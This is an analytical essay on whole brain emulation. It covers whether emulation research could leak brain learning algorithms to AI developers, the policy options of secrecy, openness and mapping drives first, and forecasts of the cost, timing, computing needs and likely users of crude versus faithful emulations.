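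Researchers could also discover an important learning rule early, perhaps in a slice of mouse cortex. But an ordinary neuroscience laboratory could do that without planning to emulate a brain, so this possibility would be a reason to worry about neuroscience in general.

Starting with animals would not necessarily avoid the problem. The critic imagines someone taking an emulated mouse cortex, enlarging it and training the result. A human cortex has roughly 1,100 times as many neurons as a mouse's, which has about 14 million. This would be a serious possibility if the emulated cortex had working plasticity. If it didn't, the developer would have to add a learning method from ordinary AI, and it is unclear why the result would be better than an ordinary AI system using the same number of chips.

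### What AI has taken from the brain

Few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but some were important. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts based the first artificial neurons on real ones in 1943. In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima designed an image-recognition network around what David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found in the visual cortex of cats, and networks descended from his dominated computer vision in the 2010s. The methods behind today's language models are based much less on the brain. Engineers train these models by gradient descent, a method neurons are not known to use.

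The critic makes no strong claim about this history, and says little has passed from neuroscience to AI because neuroscience does not yet have much worth taking. That may be true, but the same explanation would fit almost any record of past failure, so the evidence that useful parts would spread has to come from somewhere else.

People can have a copy of an intelligent system without knowing how it works. Engineers can read every number inside a language model, but they have no general theory of why it is intelligent. The same might be true of an emulation. Developers can still use part of a system without understanding it, as one team did with a worm circuit that helped control a robot arm. If a piece of emulated human cortex were similarly useful, someone would probably try using it too.

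Some companies are already looking for such parts. According to the critic, Flourish has $500 million in funding, and one of its neuroscientists says it wants to collect data at several scales to "support the discovery of the core algorithm" of the brain. Astera Neuro reportedly has a similar plan and similar funding. On this account, Flourish aims to find principles rather than make a faithful copy of a person.

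Flourish is good evidence that AI developers would want the results of emulation research. It also weakens the case against that research, because a company that spends $500 million looking for the brain's learning algorithm may find it whether or not anyone else tries to build an emulation. The critic concedes that racing to finish a human emulation first could be worth trying if such a company had found the dangerous algorithms but had not yet turned them into a powerful AI.

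### With and without a ban on AI research

By late 2026, AI systems could do research mathematics and complete long software projects, and their builders had not copied these abilities from brain scans. One participant in the 2026 debate therefore thought the leakage hardly mattered. They argued that companies would build very powerful AI anyway if governments allowed AI research to continue, and that nobody would be allowed to use what leaked if governments banned it.

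The first half of this argument is fairly persuasive. A discovery about neurons would have to be very important to speed up an industry already moving so fast, and would have to arrive before AI overtook the human brain at the things that matter. The second half is weaker. As the critic replies, a ban would be hard to enforce against people who work with small computers and new ideas, and emulation research would be a legal way to keep producing new ideas. A ban that covered AI laboratories but exempted brain laboratories might move the dangerous work into the brain laboratories.

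The benefits of emulation also depend on a ban. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations, even compressed ones, will probably never compete with purpose-built AI at mental work. It roughly estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before AGI arrives would reduce the risk of catastrophe by only about 3 in a million. Nearly all of that reduction comes from a scenario in which a worldwide moratorium on AI gives emulation time to mature and emulations then greatly reduce the risk.

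So the research could do both the most good and the most harm under a moratorium. The critic's argument is much stronger in that case, and governments would need rules about which brain research could continue. Research on how human neurons learn would be the obvious thing to restrict. Without a moratorium, both effects are probably small, and the money might be better spent elsewhere.

### Copying without understanding

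Builders could try to copy a brain without learning any principles from it, so that they had none to leak. This would work with a perfect scanner and unlimited computing power. The critic thinks any real project would have to abandon the plan, because it would need to test models of small parts, fill gaps by search and find shortcuts to save computing power. Even a machine that only copied could copy a piece of cortex as easily as a whole brain, and someone else could then train that piece.

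Byrnes doubts that copying a brain without understanding it is practical. He notes that the fastest modern computers can't simulate the individual transistors of Pong, a video game from 1972, quickly enough to play it. People instead run old games by reproducing the machine's logic. If brains are similar, builders will need to understand the brain's algorithms before it is practical to run them, so that knowledge will exist even if the builders didn't want it.

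The method could still affect the danger somewhat. One participant in the debate expects the first partial emulations to come from training large AI models on brain recordings, much as Stanford plans to do with its digital twin. The critic considers this more dangerous than building from a wiring map. Training on recordings also tends to produce flexible models of a kind that AI developers already know how to enlarge.

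### A sealed project

A single well-funded project could keep its discoveries secret until it had a faithful emulation. But it would need many specialists for many years, and any of them could leak something or take a job elsewhere. If 1,000 people work for 20 years, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of revealing something important, the chance of at least one leak is about 86% (1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰). Outsiders could also learn a lot just from hearing that a method had worked.

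Hanson and Carl Shulman disagreed in a 2008 debate about how well projects keep secrets. Hanson thought that human projects leak a lot. Shulman answered that companies commonly keep technical secrets for months, and armies for much longer, if their staff support the aim. His example was the Manhattan Project, which kept secrets from Nazi Germany better than from the Soviet Union because many of its scientists sympathised with communism. A few months of secrecy would help a project that was nearly finished but would do little for one with decades to go.

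Successful emulation could be dangerous too. Shulman described how a government that got emulations first might copy its most loyal citizens, speed them up and use them to disarm every other country. He preferred treaties with inspections to trusting whoever was in the lead. A secret project would also keep out independent testers who might notice that an emulation was unfaithful, and anyone who might object to how the project treated it.

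### Open science

OpenWorm's coordinator argued the opposite in the 2014 discussion, saying that if the public doesn't pay for such work and share the results, private companies will probably do it and keep the results to themselves. The coordinator preferred to spread the power widely to protect against tyranny.

This is close to Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning, and it is a good answer to the danger that one group will control all the emulations. But it makes the critic's problem worse, because AI developers can also read what emulation researchers publish. Hobbyists connected the fly map to video games within days of its release. That did no harm, but a working model of human learning would probably spread just as fast.

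Researchers could publish their tests, error rates and maps of small animals' brains, which help outsiders catch bad emulations and offer little to AI developers. They could withhold detailed models of how human neurons learn. Nuclear scientists and virologists make similar distinctions, with mixed success. However, withholding the learning models would prevent outsiders from checking the part of an imperfect emulation that is most likely to be wrong.

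### Mapping drives first

Byrnes would prefer to map the hypothalamus and similar structures before the cortex. They make up a very small share of the brain, so a map of them would be much cheaper than a map of the whole brain, and it would leave out the tissue AI developers most want to study. It would also leave out the signals these circuits receive from the rest of the brain, which is a limitation.

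Such a map might be useful even if nobody ever built an emulation. A commenter on *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective* suggests that an AI system could study an emulation to work out what people value, even if the emulation was too slow to be worth running. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* is sceptical, because developers can learn about human values more easily by asking people or using language models. But Byrnes wants to know what makes people care in the first place, which nobody can learn by asking them.

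Knowledge of the drives could also be misused. An operator who knew which cells produced loneliness or the wish for approval could use them to make an emulation more obedient, and a developer could give an AI system a hunger for status as easily as a capacity for compassion. Still, of the four remedies, this one seems the least likely to speed up AI.

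## Estimating how long the gap would last and who would run crude emulations

The gap would begin when someone first ran a recognisable human emulation and end when someone first ran a faithful one. Forecasters usually give a single date for "brain emulation" and often don't make clear which event they mean.

### What separates a crude emulation from a faithful one

The gap would begin with the first crude emulation. Builders would need a scan of a whole human brain, software to trace its neurons, a reasonable model of fast dynamics and enough chips to run it, and they could fill in the rest by search. The gap would last until they could build a faithful emulation, which would also require the right plasticity rules, molecular data such as the receptors at each synapse, and tests long enough to show that the emulation learned and changed as the original would have.

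Builders would have to collect the molecular data when they scanned the brain. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo, describes the danger that a team discovers, after the scan has destroyed the tissue, that it failed to label an important protein. So the gap could end for people scanned later but never for the first few.

Testing also takes a minimum amount of time. Even at five times human speed, watching an emulation for five subjective years would take a calendar year. A faithful emulation might therefore run for some time before anyone could know it was faithful.

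### Forecasts for flies, mice and humans

Schons bases the following forecasts on trends and dozens of conversations with experts. He calls the mouse and human figures optimistic, and they assume researchers first succeed with a brain of fewer than a million neurons.

| Brain | First convincing emulation | Cost | Possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit fly or larval fish | Three to eight years from early 2026 | About $100 million | Not given |
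| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

With the full error added, the date for human emulation could slip to the late 2090s. A summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* puts the cost of an insect-sized project in the low hundreds of millions of dollars and predicts that a human one will need a coalition on the scale of CERN. In May 2026 the Allen Institute repeated the estimate of three to eight years for flies and fish, and put human emulation a few decades away. This is not independent support, because one of the institute's researchers helped write the 2025 report.

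The estimate of tens of billions of dollars for a human emulation looks low even by Schons's own figures. Scaling up from the mouse at current prices, he gets about $100 billion for the first human wiring map alone. Tens of billions would be enough for a whole emulation only if scanning became much cheaper.

It is also unclear whether the late 2040s would be the beginning of the gap or nearer its end. Schons thinks any adequate emulation must include plasticity, in which case a frozen one could run before the date he forecasts. The memo treats his forecast as the date for a frozen emulation, which would put a faithful one later. On either reading, his date is for a generic emulation, not a faithful copy of a particular person.

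Past trends in neural recording suggest a very long gap. Researchers can now record about a million neurons 20 times a second. Recording all 86 billion human neurons 200 times a second would require 860,000 times as much data. According to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, recording capacity has grown about fivefold per decade, and at that rate it would take about 85 years to reach this level. Zanichelli and colleagues doubt that anyone will ever make such a recording in a person. A faithful emulation will therefore probably depend on learning to predict what neurons do from their structure and chemistry, and nobody can estimate when that will happen by extrapolating a trend.

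Wiring maps are improving much faster. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that proofreading a mouse connectome would cost $7–21 billion and that the whole project could take 17 years. By early 2026 Schons thought a mouse brain could be mapped in about five years for $100 million. If the estimate for humans fell as quickly, crude emulations could arrive much sooner, but cheaper tracing would reveal little about the plasticity rules.

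### How AI could shorten the gap or widen it

AI will probably have to do most of the neuron tracing before anyone can run even a crude copy of a particular human brain. In the largest reconstruction of human cortex so far, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron. At that rate, 86 billion neurons would take about 300 billion hours, or a year's work for 150 million people. Even with PATHFINDER's 84-fold improvement, it would be a year's work for nearly 2 million people.

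Learning plasticity rules is harder to speed up because it requires experiments on living cells. The memo describes a method in which researchers grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them, and then chemically fix and examine them. Each measurement destroys the cell, so researchers see the result at only one moment. A million measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are necessary. Even with very capable AI, researchers would have to wait one to three months for the neurons to mature.

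AI could avoid some of this delay by simulating the chemistry of a synapse molecule by molecule. With current methods, each simulated measurement costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one. One published simulation took about ten days on a supercomputer node to reproduce ten seconds in a single dendritic spine. AI might find much faster methods, but researchers would still need at least one batch of real neurons to check the results.

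The memo gives a schedule for a project that starts once AI can do all the intellectual work:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Learn and check the rules by which neurons work and change | 3 to 12 months |
| Scan, emulate and test at least one mouse | 2 to 4 months |
| Scan and reconstruct a human brain | 2 to 4 months |

These steps add up to between 7 and 20 months. The memo's most optimistic total is about six months, which would require some steps to overlap. Its more realistic estimate is more than a year.

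Even this may be too fast. The memo estimates that 16,000 microscopes would take a year to scan a human brain, assuming better optics than anyone has yet combined with the necessary tissue preparation. Finishing in three months would take 64,000. Factories make a few hundred research microscopes of this general kind a year, so someone would have to build up the industry first, or while the earlier steps were under way. The schedule also leaves no time to watch the finished emulation for a year.

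A team that followed this schedule might produce no gap, because it would learn the plasticity rules before scanning a person. The gap would come from a team that skipped the first two steps, scanned a person immediately and guessed the rules. Skipping those steps could let it run a crude emulation 5 to 16 months earlier.

AI could also widen the gap by bringing crude emulations forward by more years than faithful ones. Suppose crude emulations would otherwise arrive in 2050 and faithful ones in 2065. If AI sped up tracing and fitting enough for crude ones to arrive in 2035, but slow biological research delayed faithful ones until 2060, the gap would grow from 15 years to 25. This is plausible for AI at roughly its present level, which can learn tracing from many corrected neurons but has very little data on long-term changes at synapses. More capable AI that could plan and run the biological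 experiments would be more likely to shorten the gap.

Schons doubts that AI will speed up the whole process. It has dozens of interdependent steps, many of which involve handling tissue, and researchers may yet find they need hundreds of molecular labels instead of a few. These are good reasons to expect delays, but most apply more strongly to faithful emulations, since someone content with a crude one could ignore the missing labels.

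### What an hour would cost

Memory is the main limit on running an emulation. The memo's estimate uses a model with five compartments per neuron and about 170 trillion synapses. The estimate assumes the computer updates a synapse only when a signal arrives, which saves most of the calculation, but it must still store every synapse's state. With long-term plasticity included, this takes about 3.5 petabytes. An H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes, so the emulation needs about 44,000 of them, rounded to 40,000 in the memo.

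The memo's central estimate of 20,000 chips and its lowest of 10,000 depend on builders deleting many of the weakest synapses. It suggests that they might remove 50–90%, but nobody has tested this in a detailed brain simulation. Deleting synapses to save money is risky, because Hoffman and McGlashan's small speech network began to detect words that were absent from its input after losing its weakest connections.

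An operator could save about as much by leaving out learning as by leaving out many of the synapses. Without long-term plasticity, each synapse needs about 10 bytes, for a total of 1.7 petabytes, or about 21,000 chips. An emulation with all its synapses and the ability to learn would cost about twice as much, and perhaps more, because storing the plasticity data precisely enough to register small changes could raise the total to 4.5 petabytes, or 56,000 chips.

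At $2 per chip per hour, 20,000 chips cost $40,000 an hour and 40,000 chips cost $80,000. Running the central version continuously for a year would cost about $350 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of chip time rose about 30% in 2026. If the $2 figure predates that rise, the central version now costs closer to $52,000 an hour.

The emulation could run at up to about five times human speed. The computer must update every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and all the chips must finish before any can begin the next step. At five times human speed, the chips have 20 microseconds per step, and the neuron calculations alone take about 11. At ten times human speed, they would have only 10 microseconds, which is too short for those calculations. These are calculations on paper, and at the speed of the much simpler Fudan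 simulation, a ten-minute conversation would take 20 hours.

Even at five times human speed, each hour of the emulation's work would cost $8,000, about 40 times what the memo assumes for a senior professional. At human speed, it would cost 200 times the professional's rate. The same 20,000 chips could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

These comparisons use 2026 prices, and the first human emulation may be decades away. Epoch AI says that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips has historically grown by about 30% a year. If that continued, the cost of running an emulation for an hour at normal speed would fall from $40,000 to $200 in about 20 years, close to Schons's date for the first human emulation. Memory has improved more slowly than processing power, so the fall would probably take longer. AI would also become cheaper, so emulations might cost no more than human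 workers and still be a poor alternative to AI.

### How many could run

The memo uses AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* to estimate how many emulations the world could run. *Compute Forecast* expected the total number of chips, measured by processing power in H100 equivalents, to grow by a factor of 2.25 each year. As a check, Epoch AI's newer estimates are that companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025 and had 12 to 16 million working. Epoch AI also suggests growth by a factor of two to three in 2026. The table extends that rate to 2027, although Epoch AI warns that spending may not keep growing so fast.

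| End of year | Chips in the memo | Working chips, from Epoch AI's figures | Emulations on 1% of chips (memo) | Emulations on 1% of chips (Epoch AI's figures) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 18 million | 12–16 million | 9 | 6–8 |
| 2026 | 40 million | 24–48 million | 20 | 12–24 |
| 2027 | 100 million | 48–144 million | 50 | 24–72 |

The memo's forecast therefore holds up fairly well. A mistake in the number of chips per emulation would matter more, and so would differences in memory, as well as speed, between newer and older chips. One recent chip has 288 gigabytes of memory, so about 12,000 of them could store the 3.5 petabytes.

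Few organisations own enough chips to run an emulation. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* reports that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025. Most other operators would have to rent from a large company, which could ask what they were running. Regulators could use these companies as a point of control for as long as an emulation needed thousands of chips.

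### Who would want one

AI does most mental work far more cheaply than crude emulations would, so their customers would mainly be people who needed something only a copied brain could provide.

Scientists are the most likely to run crude emulations first. The Allen Institute hopes that emulations will let researchers study conditions such as Alzheimer's and addiction and test drugs without using scarce brain tissue. Scientists could even want a flawed emulation, because changing one receptor and watching what goes wrong is a good way to study an illness. They could also afford many short runs. Testing 10,000 settings for ten simulated minutes each would take about 1,700 hours at normal speed and cost about $67 million.

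**The dying** would have a strong motive to accept a crude emulation, but preservation would be a better option. Zanichelli and colleagues note that researchers can image chemically fixed tissue over any length of time. A patient could therefore have their brain preserved and ask that nobody scan it until faithful emulation was possible. Few could pay for an early scan, since the memo puts the current cost at around $4 billion even with improved microscopes. Carboncopies expects emulation to involve patients and their care, and lists informed consent and fair access among the issues. Consent would be especially difficult for someone with weeks to live who believed that a crude emulation was their only chance.

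**Grieving families** could buy a language model trained on a relative's messages for very little money. They would pay $40,000 for an hour with an emulation only if they cared that the answers came from the relative's own memories, as many would. But a crude emulation might invent memories as confidently as a chatbot does, and the family might not be able to tell. If the emulation was conscious, it would also be a frightened person in need of care, which the chatbot probably would not be.

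**States** might want what one particular person knew, such as a dead weapons designer or an enemy's intelligence chief. They could afford the scan, and they would not need a faithful emulation for questions whose answers they could check, such as the code to a safe. A frozen emulation would suit them because it would forget each interrogation. The main danger is cruelty, since the operator would have little reason to care whether the emulation suffered.

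**A project under an AI moratorium** would want emulations of trusted researchers because it could not use stronger AI. The memo estimates how much finishing them early would help. If a moratorium has a constant chance h of collapsing each month and an emulation takes T months to build, the probability that finishing Δ months sooner gets the emulation done before the collapse, when it otherwise would not have been, is about hΔe^(−hT). This peaks at Δ/(eT), when h = 1/T. With T at 12 and Δ at 0.3, the most that $100 million is likely to gain, the peak is 0.9%. The memo lowers this to 0.3% because the timing would rarely be ideal. It then multiplies by a 1% chance that emulations are useful and a moratorium happens, and by an assumed 10-point reduction in the risk of catastrophe, to get an estimate of 3 in a million.

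Under the same model, such a project might have reason to cut corners. If the moratorium has a 1 in 12 chance of collapsing each month, it has a 77% chance of lasting the three months needed to scan a person and guess the rest, but only a 35% chance of lasting a year. The people running the project could sincerely believe that waiting for the plasticity rules was more dangerous, and so rely on crude emulations for some of the most important work in the world.

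### A long gap before strong AI

A gap of decades is most likely if AI progress stalls or governments halt it while brain mapping continues. According to the memo, it is very unlikely that anyone will scan a whole human brain before AI reaches human level, which its author expects within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. If that is right, a long gap would require a delay in AI progress.

This case allows the widest range of harms. Without strong AI to compete with, emulations might find ordinary work once computing became cheap enough, and employers would have years to copy the most obedient ones. The values of emulations that people had come to depend on would have time to change slowly. Builders would also run many searches, each of which might cause suffering, and AI developers would have longer to borrow their methods. But early emulations would be few and expensive, and governments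 would have time to learn from mistakes and write rules.

### A short gap after strong AI

If very capable AI comes first, the gap might last only the 5 to 16 months a hasty team could save, plus the time needed to confirm that a later emulation was faithful. Crude emulations would have little economic or military power, because AI would do almost everything better, and most of the harm would fall on the emulations themselves.

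A short gap would not necessarily mean less suffering. If 20 emulations ran at normal speed throughout a 20-year gap, they would accumulate 400 years of experience. In a 16-month gap, 1% of 100 million chips could run 50 emulations at five times human speed, producing about 330 years. AI could also design and run the searches with few people watching, and lawmakers might still be arguing about definitions when the gap ended.

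### No gap

There would be no gap if builders learned the plasticity rules and tested them in animals before scanning a person, or if guessed settings never produced a recognisable mind. The first human emulation to run would then be faithful, leaving only the dangers of faithful copies, such as theft, coercion and one person's copies gaining too much influence.

Crude emulations could still appear after faithful ones. An operator could halve the number of chips by switching off long-term plasticity, or save more chips by deleting weak synapses, and would know how to do both from the start. Customers who wanted only an hour's conversation might not notice the difference. Rules on minimum fidelity would therefore be necessary even if the gap never occurred.
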